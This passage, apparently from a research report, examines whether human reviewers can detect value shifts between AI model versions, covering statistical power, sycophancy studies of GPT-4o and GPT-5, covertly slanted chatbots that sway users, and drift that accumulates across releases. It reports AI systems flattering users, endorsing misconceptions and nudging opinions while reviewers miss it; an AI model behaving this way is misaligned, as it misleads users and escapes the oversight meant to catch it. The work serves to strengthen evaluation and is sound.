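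Discrimination tests pick up any difference between versions, including differences unrelated to values. Raters might identify the new version in 95% of pairs because it uses fewer bullet points. To test whether raters perceive differences in values, a developer can put both versions' answers into the same format or ask a directed question such as "Which answer is more favourable to immigration?" A directed question only works if someone already suspects that the versions differ on that topic.

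The triangle test doesn't require a suspicion about which quality differs, but it is less powerful. At a d′ of 1, a taster finds the odd sample about 42% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. With the same sensitivity, a taster who knows which quality to look for and compares two samples is right about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The triangle test also assumes that the two matching samples are alike. That is true of two glasses from one bottle, but two answers from the same version may take different stances, and a reviewer could then pick one of them as the odd one out. Three sets of answers would work better than three single answers.

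### How many comparisons a panel needs

Whichever test a developer uses, the result could be luck. Statistical power is the probability that a test of a given size detects a difference that exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the standard approximation for a choice between two answers. With a 5% two-sided test, which raises a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no difference, and 80% power, it becomes

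n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4δ²) ≈ 1.96/δ²

Here n is the number of comparisons and δ is the distance between the true share and one half. In the first expression, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The 1.96 at the end matches the first one only by coincidence. Halving δ quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

| True share choosing the new version | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
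|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 | 26,300 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 200 | 260 |
| 65% | 90 | 120 |

The formula works for both preference votes and forced-choice discrimination. It counts only comparisons in which the rater chose a side. If raters call 40% of the pairs a tie, as they might with two nearly identical versions, the 4,900 comparisons in the second row require about 8,200 pairs.

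With 200 comparisons, a developer has a good chance of detecting a 60/40 split but will usually miss a 52/48 one. Lee argues that in human evaluation generally, a failure to find a difference often results from too few judgments and doesn't establish that two models are equivalent.

It is less clear how often this problem arises in practice. Lee analysed 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers. Each pair had at least 200 votes. Six pairs had a split of 60/40 or closer, and the typical pair among those six would have needed about 500 votes for 90% power. The median split across all 34 pairs was 82/18, which 26 votes would have established, although Lee's summary describes small margins as the usual case. Successive versions from one developer are probably closer together than a typical Arena pair, so the six close pairs are likely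 a better guide to how many votes comparing them would take.

Lee also suggests starting with a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the margin. In one of the paper's examples, 50 votes split 56/44, which implies a need for about 730 votes. But with a pilot that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%. It can reveal a large difference but can't reliably estimate how many votes are needed to detect a small one.

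Small differences are also harder to detect when judgments share a leaning. With a true share of 55%, 1,051 independent judgments give 90% power. Lee calculates that if the judgments correlate at just 0.001, no number of them is enough, because the shared error never averages out. This calculation is deliberately pessimistic, and Lee found almost no such correlation among Arena votes on the same prompt. A developer's own panel may be more prone to shared error than thousands of unrelated visitors, because its members have all studied the same instructions.

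### Earlier warnings about small studies

Human evaluations of language technology can be too small to detect subtle differences. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. In 69% of them, raters scored 100 or fewer texts, and three ratings per text was the most common design. In simulations based on typical rating data, three raters and 100 texts gave less than an 80% chance of detecting a difference smaller than a fifth of the rating scale. Even under more favourable assumptions, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a twentieth of the scale required ten or more raters per text.

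Small studies also exaggerate the differences they do find. Card and colleagues give the example of two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. A sample of 25 people would detect this preference only about 30% of the time, because the result is statistically significant only if at least 18 of them, or 72%, choose the same system. Every sample that correctly detects the preference therefore overstates it. The same would apply to a small review panel that reports a striking shift in a new version's values.

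Wei and Jia (2021) calculated in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* that detecting a one-point difference on a 100-point scale in machine translation takes at least 10,000 ratings, even from a hypothetical rater who never makes a mistake. Their target was 95% power, which is stricter than usual. A perfect rater still needs many translations because the translations vary in quality. A model's stance also varies from one answer to the next, and better raters can't remove that variation.

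Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, analyzed 4,004 comparisons between systems that Microsoft's translation team had run over two years, with about 600 ratings per system. For ten language pairs, they calculated the smallest difference the evaluations could reliably detect, which ranged from 1.0 to 4.4 points. In nine of the ten pairs, the median difference between systems was too small to detect reliably.

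More recent work suggests that planning the sample size in advance is practical. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculated the sample size needed for each of three pairs of language models whose scores on automatically marked questions differed by 6 to 10 percentage points. In repeated draws from the real results, samples of those sizes detected the difference 80% to 83% of the time, close to the intended 80%. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) simulated its listening study beforehand, concluded that it needed at least 80 people, and recruited 106.

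### Measuring a threshold for values

A developer could plan a review panel better if it knew the smallest value shift its reviewers can perceive. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, found such a threshold for sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a word sounds. They showed people 3,207 English words and phrases, such as "did not harm" and "severe", in groups of four, and ten people picked the most positive and most negative term in each group. A term's score, which ranges from −1 to 1, is the share of times people chose it as most positive minus the share of times they chose it as most negative.

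The researchers then grouped pairs of terms by the gap between their scores and plotted how often people agreed that the higher-scoring term was more positive. Agreement was about 50% when the gap was close to zero and rose as the gap widened. They set the threshold at the gap beyond which they could be 99.9% confident that agreement was above 50%. That gap was 0.069, about 3.5% of the scale.

More judgments would lower this threshold by narrowing the uncertainty, whereas a threshold set at 75% correct wouldn't fall in this way. The measured threshold also describes the combined choices of many raters, and individuals disagreed with the majority answer 20% of the time. It still gives a sense of scale. When the researchers added adverbs such as "very" and "fairly" to positive words, 35% of the resulting phrases scored within 0.069 of the plain word. A new model version could add or drop many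 such adverbs without readers noticing any one of them.

No published study appears to have measured this kind of threshold for a model's expressed values. To do so, researchers could train a series of checkpoints that differ by known amounts on a topic, using graded mixtures of opinion as Liu and colleagues did. They would measure each checkpoint's expressed values over thousands of answers, then show raters sets of 1, 10 or 40 answers from two checkpoints and ask which set is more favourable to a given position on the topic. Some pairs of sets would come from the same checkpoint, to show how raters answer when there is no difference.

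Plotting the share of correct choices against the true difference would give the threshold, which is the difference at which raters choose correctly 75% of the time. Raters who read 40 answers from each side might, for example, need a shift of 0.15 on immigration. A perfect count of stances in the same number of answers needs a shift of only 0.05, so the gap would measure how much raters miss. The study would need raters with opposing views on each topic, since a person who shares a model's leaning may read it as neutral. It would also need to cover several topics and starting points, because the starting point affects how many answers are needed. Detecting a rise in support from 45% to 50% with 80% power takes about 1,560 answers from each version, while a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 690, because answers vary most when opinion is evenly split.

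### Faint differences and rare ones

The rise in support for immigration could come from all the neutral answers becoming slightly more supportive or from a few becoming openly supportive. If they all shifted slightly, the change would be too faint for a reviewer to perceive in any single answer. A reviewer would easily notice an openly supportive answer, but would have difficulty seeing enough of them.

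The difficulty is greatest when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model sometimes praises users for stopping their medication, and a new version does so in 0.3% of answers where the old one did so in 0.1%. If p is the rate and a reviewer reads n answers,

probability of meeting at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A reviewer who reads 100 answers has about a 10% chance of seeing the dangerous behaviour in the old version and a 26% chance in the new one, where it is three times as common. The reviewer would have to read about 1,000 answers from the new version to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If ten testers each read 100 answers, on average one would see the behaviour in the old version and two or three would see it in the new one. Few managers would recognise the increase from those reports.

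Finding an example doesn't show that anything has changed, because the old version also produced some. To detect the increase with 80% power, reviewers would have to check about 7,800 answers from each version. They would expect to find about 8 examples from the old version and 23 from the new one.

More perceptive reviewers wouldn't help much here, because anyone would recognise the behaviour on sight. Reviewers need either prompts that bring the behaviour out or far more answers, which in practice means having software search them. Suppose the behaviour occurs only when users mention their medication, which they do in 1% of conversations, and its rate in those conversations has risen from 10% to 30%. About 60 answers from each version in such conversations are enough to establish the increase, and nine from the newer version give a 95% chance of seeing at least one example.

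This shortcut depends on knowing where to look. Lee analyses a procedure that partly removes that requirement. Reviewers first make a few judgments on every type of prompt, then make the rest on the types where the models seem to differ most. This helps when the difference is concentrated in a few types, but Lee proves that when it is spread evenly, no allocation of judgments does substantially better than a proportional one. The procedure also can't detect changes on prompts or settings that nobody included. The change in Kaplan's model, for example, hardly showed until he switched reasoning off.

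To detect a faint difference, reviewers should compare sets of answers from both versions side by side, and the developer should combine many of their judgments. Training reviewers on the cues that distinguish the versions also helps, since the readers who relied on length in Zhao's experiment were using an outdated cue. A fixed set of well-chosen prompts can make each judgment more informative. Lee found that raters' choices varied about a third less from prompt to prompt on a curated test than on Chatbot Arena, where visitors ask whatever they like. Wei and colleagues recommend checking the results at a few points planned in advance and stopping early on comparisons that are already clear, which saved up to 18% of the ratings without losing statistical power.

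When reviewers report no change, a developer can test whether they would have noticed one by adding to their reading a few answers with a known fault and pairs of answer sets that differ by a known shift. If reviewers catch the planted faults, they would probably have caught natural ones had they met any, and the developer should have them read more answers or better-targeted ones. If they miss the planted shifts, reading more in the same way is unlikely to help, and the developer has to change how the reviewers compare the versions.

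## What raters notice without help

Without planted faults, prepared prompts or word counts, a reviewer reads some answers and forms an impression. Nobody knows how well reviewers can notice a change in values this way. No published study appears to have asked raters what had changed between adjacent checkpoints, or which of two successive versions wrote an answer.

In some of the experiments closest to this question, people saw two models and could compare them, as a reviewer does. In others, they used a single model, as most people do after a release. Someone who sees only one model can notice that it is slanted but not that it has changed, so the two sets of results can't be combined into one detection rate.

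### People who saw two models

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, some users said they wanted the old model back. An anonymous developer then built a website to test that preference. According to VentureBeat, the site showed visitors two answers to the same prompt without naming the models, and they voted for one. After 5, 10 or 20 rounds, visitors learned which model they had chosen more often.

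VentureBeat's only results came from visitors who posted their scores on social media, a slight majority of whom preferred GPT-5. These people chose both to take the test and to publish the outcome, so their scores are weak evidence about users in general. Individual scores are also weak evidence. Someone who picks at random over five rounds has a 37.5% chance of choosing the same model at least four times. Over 20 rounds, the chance of a split of 15 to 5 or wider is only about 4%.

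The site tested which model visitors preferred, not whether they could tell the models apart. Both models were instructed to give short answers without formatting because, according to the site's developer, it would otherwise be "too easy to see which one is which". This is one person's untested impression. If it's right, readers could have told the versions apart by length and formatting without those instructions, before considering what the answers recommended.

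Surge AI ran a more careful comparison of the same two models at its own expense. The company sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, so it benefits when human evaluation turns up something interesting. It paid 490 evaluators, who spent 750 hours on 850 conversations. Each evaluator wrote a prompt on a personal subject, such as a difficult life decision, and received an answer from each model, labeled A and B in random order. The evaluator then graded both answers on 13 qualities, explained the grades in writing and chose an overall winner.

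GPT-4o won 48% of the comparisons and GPT-5 won 43%, with 9% tied. Surge AI overstates this result by calling it a "clear preference" for GPT-4o. Excluding ties, GPT-4o won about 53% of roughly 774 decisions. If the evaluators had no preference, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. Detecting a 53/47 preference with 80% power would take roughly 2,200 decisions.

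The evaluators did see a difference between the models, despite the near-tie. They marked GPT-4o down for sycophancy in 9% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2%, a gap far too large to be due to chance and in the same direction as OpenAI's own measurements. However, the form listed sycophancy among the 13 qualities, so the evaluators didn't have to think of it themselves, as OpenAI's testers would have had to in April.

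Some evaluators' written comments describe a difference in values. One evaluator wrote about a lack of success in dating. GPT-4o's answer was mostly reassurance, while GPT-5's suggested asking trusted friends for feedback and working on self-awareness. The evaluator preferred GPT-5 because GPT-4o had "only validated the user". Following one answer would mean acting differently from following the other, so they differed in more than tone. Another evaluator, with a different prompt, found GPT-5's advice logical but thought GPT-4o had understood the vulnerability behind the question and replied like a friend. Both noticed that GPT-4o offered more comfort, but they disagreed about whether that was good.

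Most of the comments Surge AI reports are about style: emojis, bullet points, formulaic follow-up questions, and answers that read like articles. The study's design encouraged this, because the prompts dealt with personal conversation and none of the 13 qualities covered which side an answer took. The comments therefore don't show whether the evaluators would have noticed a shift on immigration.

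### When the tone stays the same

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues did the opposite in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), varying agreement while keeping tone much the same. They asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to repair two faulty programs, each with four planted errors, using a different chatbot for each program. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Before either one replied, another language model identified any mistaken beliefs in the student's message. The sycophantic chatbot then endorsed those beliefs, and the other corrected them. When a message contained no mistaken beliefs, the two chatbots were meant to behave alike.

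Students who used the sycophantic chatbot corrected fewer of their misconceptions, spent more time following unhelpful advice and did significantly worse on the task. Yet 17 of the 24 students (71%) said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots, and on average the students rated both as equally helpful and reliable.

This study comes closest to testing whether people notice a value difference between two variants, and the participants did badly. But it was small, and the participants were beginners, who by definition couldn't easily tell that a belief was mistaken. They also used the chatbots one after the other, on different programs, while concentrating on the repair. An experienced engineer looking for flattery would probably have done better. That advantage may shrink on moral and political questions, where a reviewer can't check the chatbot's agreement against a correct answer.

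### What readers write down without a form

Surge AI's evaluators had a list of qualities to grade, but a small exercise in Nakajima and Mizuno's *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) didn't use one. GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick each rewrote the same 40 scientific abstracts. Two raters, Nakajima and a research assistant, read each original next to its two rewrites without knowing which model had written which, and each noted any recurring patterns.

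The raters found many habits of wording and punctuation. Later counts confirmed that some of these appeared mainly in one model's rewrites. GPT-5 added em dashes in 13 of its 40 rewrites, and Llama 4 Maverick added them in none. Llama 4 Maverick used "we" less often than the original in 28 rewrites, while GPT-5 did so in 7.

The raters agreed less about content. Only three of the 11 patterns in their notes came from both raters: undefined abbreviations, changed notation and missing details. The other eight each came from one rater, including the two closest to a difference in values: cautious wording that became assertive, and claims of importance that the original hadn't made. A model that habitually drops "weakly" from a reported effect gives readers a different picture of how certain the science is.

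The patterns were easy to check once they had names. The assistant checked all 80 rewrites by hand for 14 items of wording and punctuation, and a computer count gave the same answer in 97.1% of the 1,120 decisions. These people were much better at confirming a pattern than at finding it on their own, although the items they confirmed were simple.

Two readers are too few to establish a general rate, and they compared each rewrite with its original, not one model with the other. The models also came from different companies, so they probably differed more than two successive versions would. Nakajima and Mizuno meant the exercise to check whether the rewrites had kept the abstracts' content, and they warn that it doesn't estimate how often the patterns occur.

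### Saying which model wrote a text

Most experiments on identifying a text's source have asked people to tell human writing from machine writing. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), 203 people compared real online group discussions with simulated ones and picked out the human conversation 61% of the time (a d′ of about 0.4). They did worse when Llama 3 70B had written the simulation than when GPT-4o had, and longer conversations seemed to be easier. Since people found this hard, they are unlikely to find it easy to tell two versions of one model apart by reading a few ordinary answers, unless one version has a conspicuous habit.

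Software can tell models apart from very little text. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies a model from its one-word answers to short questions. This works because models have odd preferences that persist when a question is repeated. For example, one model will repeatedly answer "petrichor" where most answer "lavender". Of 96 services checked that claimed to run a particular model, 92 matched the claim. The method can also show whether the model behind a name has changed.

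So models differ in detectable ways, even in single words. But the differences this method detects are quirks with no bearing on values, and detecting them requires asking set questions and counting the answers, which a person reading ordinary conversations doesn't do.

### People who used one model

Users of a slanted model often fail to notice the slant even when it is large. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues showed this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), an online experiment with 1,506 Americans. Each participant wrote a short reply to a post asking whether social media is good for society. About 500 wrote without help, and about 1,000 had a writing assistant that suggested how their text might continue.

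The assistant ran on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made it argue to half of its users that social media was good, and to the other half that it was bad. Independent judges found that 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported the intended side. The hypothetical shift on immigration in the earlier examples, from 10% to 15% support, is much smaller.

Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether the suggestions had been "reasonable and balanced". Of those who shared the assistant's view, 10% said no, compared with 30% of those who held the opposite view. Participants who held the opposite view were still mostly satisfied: more than half said yes, and only 15% thought the assistant lacked knowledge or expertise.

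The assistant also changed what people wrote and thought. People who used it were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue for its side in a given sentence. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

The figures of 10% and 30% probably understate how many people noticed the slant. The question combined "reasonable" with "balanced", and someone who saw that every suggestion praised social media might still have found the praise reasonable. The gap between the two groups is also uncertain, because the researchers asked participants for their original opinion only at the end of the study, and the assistant had influenced some of the answers by then. The researchers may therefore have counted people the assistant had won over, who were perhaps the least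 likely to have noticed the slant, as sharing its view from the start. Jakesch and colleagues measured this distortion and found it small.

### Asking directly about bias

A more direct question produced a higher figure. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues randomly assigned each of 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot built on GPT-3.5. Participants discussed unfamiliar political topics with it, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. They also played a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They sent at least three messages in each task and five on average.

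The slants were large. On a standard political questionnaire, the neutral chatbot declined to take a position on 76% of the questions, the conservative one on 6% and the liberal one on none. When the researchers asked at the end whether the chatbot was biased, 54% of the people who had used a slanted one answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes". The share was the same for Democrats and Republicans.

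In signal detection terms, 54% is a hit rate, and interpreting it requires a false alarm rate. Fisher and colleagues were interested only in missed bias, so they kept everyone who used the neutral chatbot in their analysis, whatever those people said about it. If 30% of them also called their chatbot biased, d′ would be about 0.6. If half did, it would be 0.1, hardly better than guessing. Many people expect AI systems to be biased, and a direct question may well prompt them to say so.

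The chatbots' methods help to explain why the slant was easy to miss. Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the persuasion techniques in the budget conversations and found no significant difference between the slanted chatbots and the neutral one, though the result was close to the threshold for significance. The chatbots differed in the considerations they raised. The conservative one emphasised safety and support for veterans, and the liberal one emphasised investment in education and welfare. All of these are sensible topics in a discussion of a city budget. To see the slant, a participant had to think of what was missing, which is much easier with a second answer to compare.

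People who recognised the bias seemed to be influenced as much as people who didn't, with no significant difference on either task. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot moved an average of 5.7% out of education and 5.5% into veterans' services. Fisher and colleagues caution that the study may have been too small to detect an effect of noticing the bias, and that they couldn't randomly assign people to notice it. If the result holds, a reviewer who correctly reports a slant may still have absorbed some of it, and could therefore judge the change more leniently.

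### How people describe a model that takes their side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied advice on personal conflicts, where the slant favours the user rather than a political party. Their preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports two experiments. In one, 804 people read a dilemma and imagined themselves as the person asking, whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a single reply, which either took their side or didn't. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o.

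Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality in both experiments. They trusted the model more, by 6% to 9% depending on the experiment and the kind of trust, and were 13% more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

Participants also wrote down their impressions. Some described the sycophantic model as "objective" and "fair", or said that it had given them an honest assessment. People who had used the other model made such remarks about as often, although neither model in the live experiment was neutral. The researchers had instructed the sycophantic model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

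In March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues published an expanded version in *Science* under the same title. It added a third experiment, in which 801 people read replies that they believed came from either a person or an AI system. The supposed source didn't change how the replies affected their judgement. Replies that took the reader's side had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective, so trusting a model to be fair seems to leave a person more open to its slant.

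### Agreement and tone

Jakesch and colleagues' results suggest that a slant is harder to see when it agrees with the reader. This is plausible, since people tend to read statements they already believe as fact. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) offers some support. People in the study prepared for a discussion using a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed neutral or opposed them, and they criticised the opposing chatbot for being rigid and inconsistent in its stance.

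The other experiments don't settle the matter. Participants in the live-chat study described the model as objective about as often when it opposed them as when it agreed with them, but counting remarks in free text is a crude measure. Fisher's 54% combines people whose chatbot shared their party's views with people whose chatbot opposed them. The claim therefore rests mainly on one experiment with one topic and a strong slant.

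If Jakesch's rates carried over to a review panel, the number of reviewers who noticed a slant would depend on how many shared it. If ten reviewers all saw a strongly slanted model and nine shared its slant, about one would notice. If five shared it, two would. Either way, the person deciding on the release would hear about the slant from only a small minority. In the one-sided panel, the objection would probably come from the reviewer known to disagree with everyone else, so colleagues could easily dismiss it as a political complaint. A later section discusses aids that make a slant visible to people who share it.

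Several studies also suggest that people notice tone sooner than position. Surge AI's evaluators mostly wrote about manner, the web developer had to remove the formatting to keep the test blind, and the students in Bo's experiment missed a difference in agreement when the tone hardly changed. But these studies used different models, tasks and questions, and none measured how often the same people noticed each kind of change.

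The first experiment by Cheng and colleagues came nearest to testing this, because it varied both the tone of the model's replies and the position they took. Half the replies were warm and informal, and half were neutral and machine-like. Tone had modest effects on how much people trusted the model's morals and wanted to use it again, but no significant effect on whether they thought they were in the right. The reply's position changed that belief regardless of tone. Reviewers who focus on a version's tone are therefore likely to miss the part that affects users' decisions. The researchers didn't ask participants which of the two they had noticed.

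### Changes that users spotted quickly

Users sometimes notice changes in a new version's behaviour quickly. They were mocking the April 2025 update of GPT-4o within a weekend. VentureBeat reports that complaints about GPT-5's coldness filled user forums within hours of its release in August, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option a day after retiring it.

Some of this speed comes from the number of users. If only one user in 100,000 notices a change and posts about it, a service with 100 million users still gets 1,000 complaints. A panel of ten testers with the same perception would almost certainly report nothing. The users in August also knew that the model had changed, because OpenAI had announced it. Measuring how much of their reaction reflected perception would require knowing how many people complain when they merely believe that a model has changed, and no public source seems to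 give that figure.

Habit probably helped as well. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, frequent chatbot users looking for the AI's answer relied on cues that still distinguished GPT-5 from a human, such as punctuation and typing errors, and had stopped relying on length. People who use a chatbot every day remember in detail how it usually writes and compare a new version with that memory, but the cues in this experiment were matters of style.

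GPT-5 was also unusually easy to spot. Nakajima and Mizuno measured how much the word choices of 23 models differed from those of earlier models by the same company, and GPT-5 had one of the two largest differences. A detector trained on rewrites by OpenAI's earlier models caught only 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites, whereas detectors trained the same way caught more than 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 models tested. These measurements come from scientific abstracts, not chats, but they suggest that readers could have sensed the change from vocabulary alone.

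OpenAI changed GPT-5's values by making it less sycophantic, but it also changed the model's style, so that it was less effusive and used fewer emojis. The complaints that VentureBeat quotes are about style. One Reddit user comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 complained of getting a single sentence instead of "a little paragraph with an exclamation point."

Users who made such complaints may have noticed only that the answers were shorter and plainer, or they may have felt the loss of a companion that took their side and described it as coldness. In the second case, they noticed a change in values without naming it, much as OpenAI's testers had in April. The complaints alone don't show which is true. Surge AI's evaluators, who had a category for sycophancy and two answers to compare, did identify the difference, so people who were looking for it could see it.

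The April reaction is better evidence that users can perceive values, because they objected to what ChatGPT endorsed as well as to how it sounded. But such agreement was already common. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose posters the community had judged to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The GPT-4o version they tested dated from November 2024, five months before the update that users mocked. They didn't test the April update, so it is unclear how much of what users noticed was more agreement and how much was more enthusiasm.

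## Small changes that add up over many versions

The GPT-4o version that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was more balanced than the withdrawn update, but it may also have been too sycophantic. If a developer judges each version only against the version before or after it, the standard changes as the model changes.

### Fifteen steps that nobody notices

The problem is easiest to see as an argument:

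1. Each version differs from its predecessor by too little for reviewers to notice.
2. When reviewers notice no difference, the developer approves the new version.
3. The small differences point the same way, so over many versions they add up to a large one.

A developer that approves many small changes can end up approving a large one that no one has considered. This resembles the sorites paradox, in which a heap of sand seems to remain a heap each time someone removes a single grain. The problem with models is easier, because anyone with the right records can measure the total change.

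Suppose a model supports rent control in 50% of its answers, and fifteen updates each add two percentage points, bringing support to 80%. The power formula gives how many answers a reviewer would have to count from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Versions compared | Support for rent control | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 50% and 52% | 9,800 |
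| Fifteenth and sixteenth | 78% and 80% | 6,500 |
| First and fourth | 50% and 56% | 1,080 |
| First and eighth | 50% and 64% | 190 |
| First and sixteenth | 50% and 80% | 36 |

These numbers assume that the reviewer never misreads a stance, so real readers would need more.

If a developer collects 200 new answers from each version for every comparison, the chance of a significant result at any one update is about 7%, compared with 5% if nothing had changed. Over all fifteen updates, the developer would get at least one alarm about two times in three, but an unchanged model would also set off an alarm slightly more than half the time. A manager could reasonably dismiss the occasional alarm at each step. Comparing each version with the first, again using 200 answers from each, would probably reveal the drift by the eighth version.

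Reviewers can't realistically detect a two-point change between versions, since that takes nearly 10,000 answers per version on every topic. They also don't control the direction of the changes. But they can measure how far each version has moved from a fixed reference version, instead of passing it because it looks like its predecessor.

The argument's weakest assumption is that the steps all go in the same direction. If each two-point step went up or down at random, the model would typically end about 8 points from where it started, not 30. But some pressures do persist across updates. A reward signal that favours agreeable answers will keep doing so until someone changes it, and a model trained on its predecessor's answers may inherit that model's leanings.

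### Whether real model families drift this way

Few researchers have followed one family of models long enough to find out whether small changes add up. Aksoy, Weber and colleagues note in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* that most studies still test a single version once, although developers often update commercial models without telling users.

*"Turning right"?*, the clearest report of a trend, tested several versions of ChatGPT on the Political Compass questionnaire more than 3,000 times in all. Every version scored in the libertarian-left quarter, but newer versions were significantly further to the right. According to ZME Science, the versions that had moved included the November snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. A reviewer who checked only which quarter a model fell into would have missed the shift.

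*Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) describes the difference between the two models as negligible. On scales from −10 to 10, the economic score moved from −6.59 for GPT-3.5 to −5.40 for GPT-4, and the social score moved from −6.07 to −4.73. Five more economic shifts of the same size and direction would move the model past the centre. There is no evidence that OpenAI's models continued to shift this way. The example shows only that a change judged negligible between two versions may not be negligible if it repeats.

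Both results depend on a questionnaire with known weaknesses. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Same Model, Different Politics?*, point out that studies of ideological drift typically assume the language of the questions makes no difference. They tested this assumption in English and Spanish across three generations of models.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* reports even-handedness scores for more releases, and they move in both directions. Claude gained about 15 points, from 36.5% for Claude 3 Opus to 51.8% for Opus 4.7, with small reversals on the way. The latest release added 3.5 of those points. Gemini fell from 62.7% for version 2.5 Pro to 56.6% for 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's models rose to a peak with GPT-5, fell for three releases in a row and then partly recovered. These changes are too uneven to fit a slow, steady slide. Some were also large enough for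 a moderate-sized test to detect, so if they went unnoticed, it would be because nobody ran the test.

Gradual value drift across released versions is a plausible risk that researchers have not yet clearly documented. Researchers outside the developer would find this hard to do, because they would need to ask many versions of one model family the same questions and collect enough answers to detect small changes.

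### Comparing with a fixed version

A developer can guard against drift by choosing a reference version and comparing every candidate with it as well as with the previous version. Bhatia and colleagues did something similar within individual training runs, measuring each model's drift from the start of a training phase to its end rather than from one saved checkpoint to the next.

One objection is that outsiders lose access to old versions when a company retires them, as Timoneda found with Grok 3, though developers can keep the weights of their own models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, makes the same point about elections, noting that a scholar who wants to know how a chatbot's past answers affected voting can't recover those answers afterwards. It recommends systems that regularly ask models a wide range of questions, for example daily or weekly.

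Saved answers can stand in for a retired version, as they did in Timoneda's audit. Their main limitation is that reviewers can't ask new questions. If a topic becomes controversial in 2027, answers saved in 2026 will help only if they happen to cover it. Saving answers on many more topics than seem necessary takes few resources, and 200 answers per topic would be enough to detect the 14-point drift in the rent control example.

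It's also important to save the answers, not just a score. A score is useful only if readers know which version it describes and when someone measured it. *The Moving Target* criticises model cards, the documents developers publish about their models, for quoting scores without a measurement date and reusing them for later checkpoints. A new version may then appear to match the reference because nobody has tested it.

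Another objection is that some drift is desirable. OpenAI wanted GPT-5 to be less sycophantic than GPT-4o, and a developer should not return to a reference version that flatters its users. That is true. Comparing a new version with the reference tells reviewers how large the total change is, but they still have to decide whether they want it. If the change is acceptable, the developer can make a newer version the reference.

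Moving the reference version too easily is risky, because a developer who adopts each new release as the reference is back to comparing neighbouring versions. A sensible rule would be to move the reference only after someone has reviewed the total change on a topic and explicitly approved it. Statistical methods can also keep a running account of change across updates, as *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) proposes, and a later section explains how.

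A single fixed reference can mislead too. On the even-handedness test, GPT-4 averaged 40.8% and GPT-5.2 averaged 43.0%, so a developer who used only GPT-4 as a reference would conclude that little had changed. But GPT-5, released between them, scored 64.7%, so the developer would miss the later fall of almost 22 points. Comparing each version with both an old reference and its immediate predecessor avoids this.

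Versions a year or more apart differ in response length, vocabulary and ability as well as in values, so a reviewer asked for a general impression might easily report a difference and still miss the change on rent control.

### Standards that shift with what people see

A fixed reference keeps the model's starting point in view, but reviewers' standards may change as well. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments with students at Harvard. In the simplest, 21 students saw 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and decided whether each one was blue. For half of the students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw a constant mix didn't change their judgments.

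The same thing happened with more complex judgements. In one experiment, 48 students decided whether computer-generated faces were threatening. As threatening faces became rare, students began to see more neutral faces as threats. In another, 84 students acted as members of a research ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals. For some students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from about a third to about 4%. These students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people a plant described as a remedy for itching that would make them itch. Students who saw a constant mix did not become more likely to reject them.

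The shift occurred even when the researchers told students that blue dots would become less common, and again when they asked students to judge consistently. It also occurred when they offered $10 to the five most consistent students, although it was smaller in that group than in the others whose blue dots became rare. Gilbert told Medical Xpress (2018) that "simply being aware of this problem is not sufficient to prevent it" and suggested that institutions might need mechanisms to guard against it.

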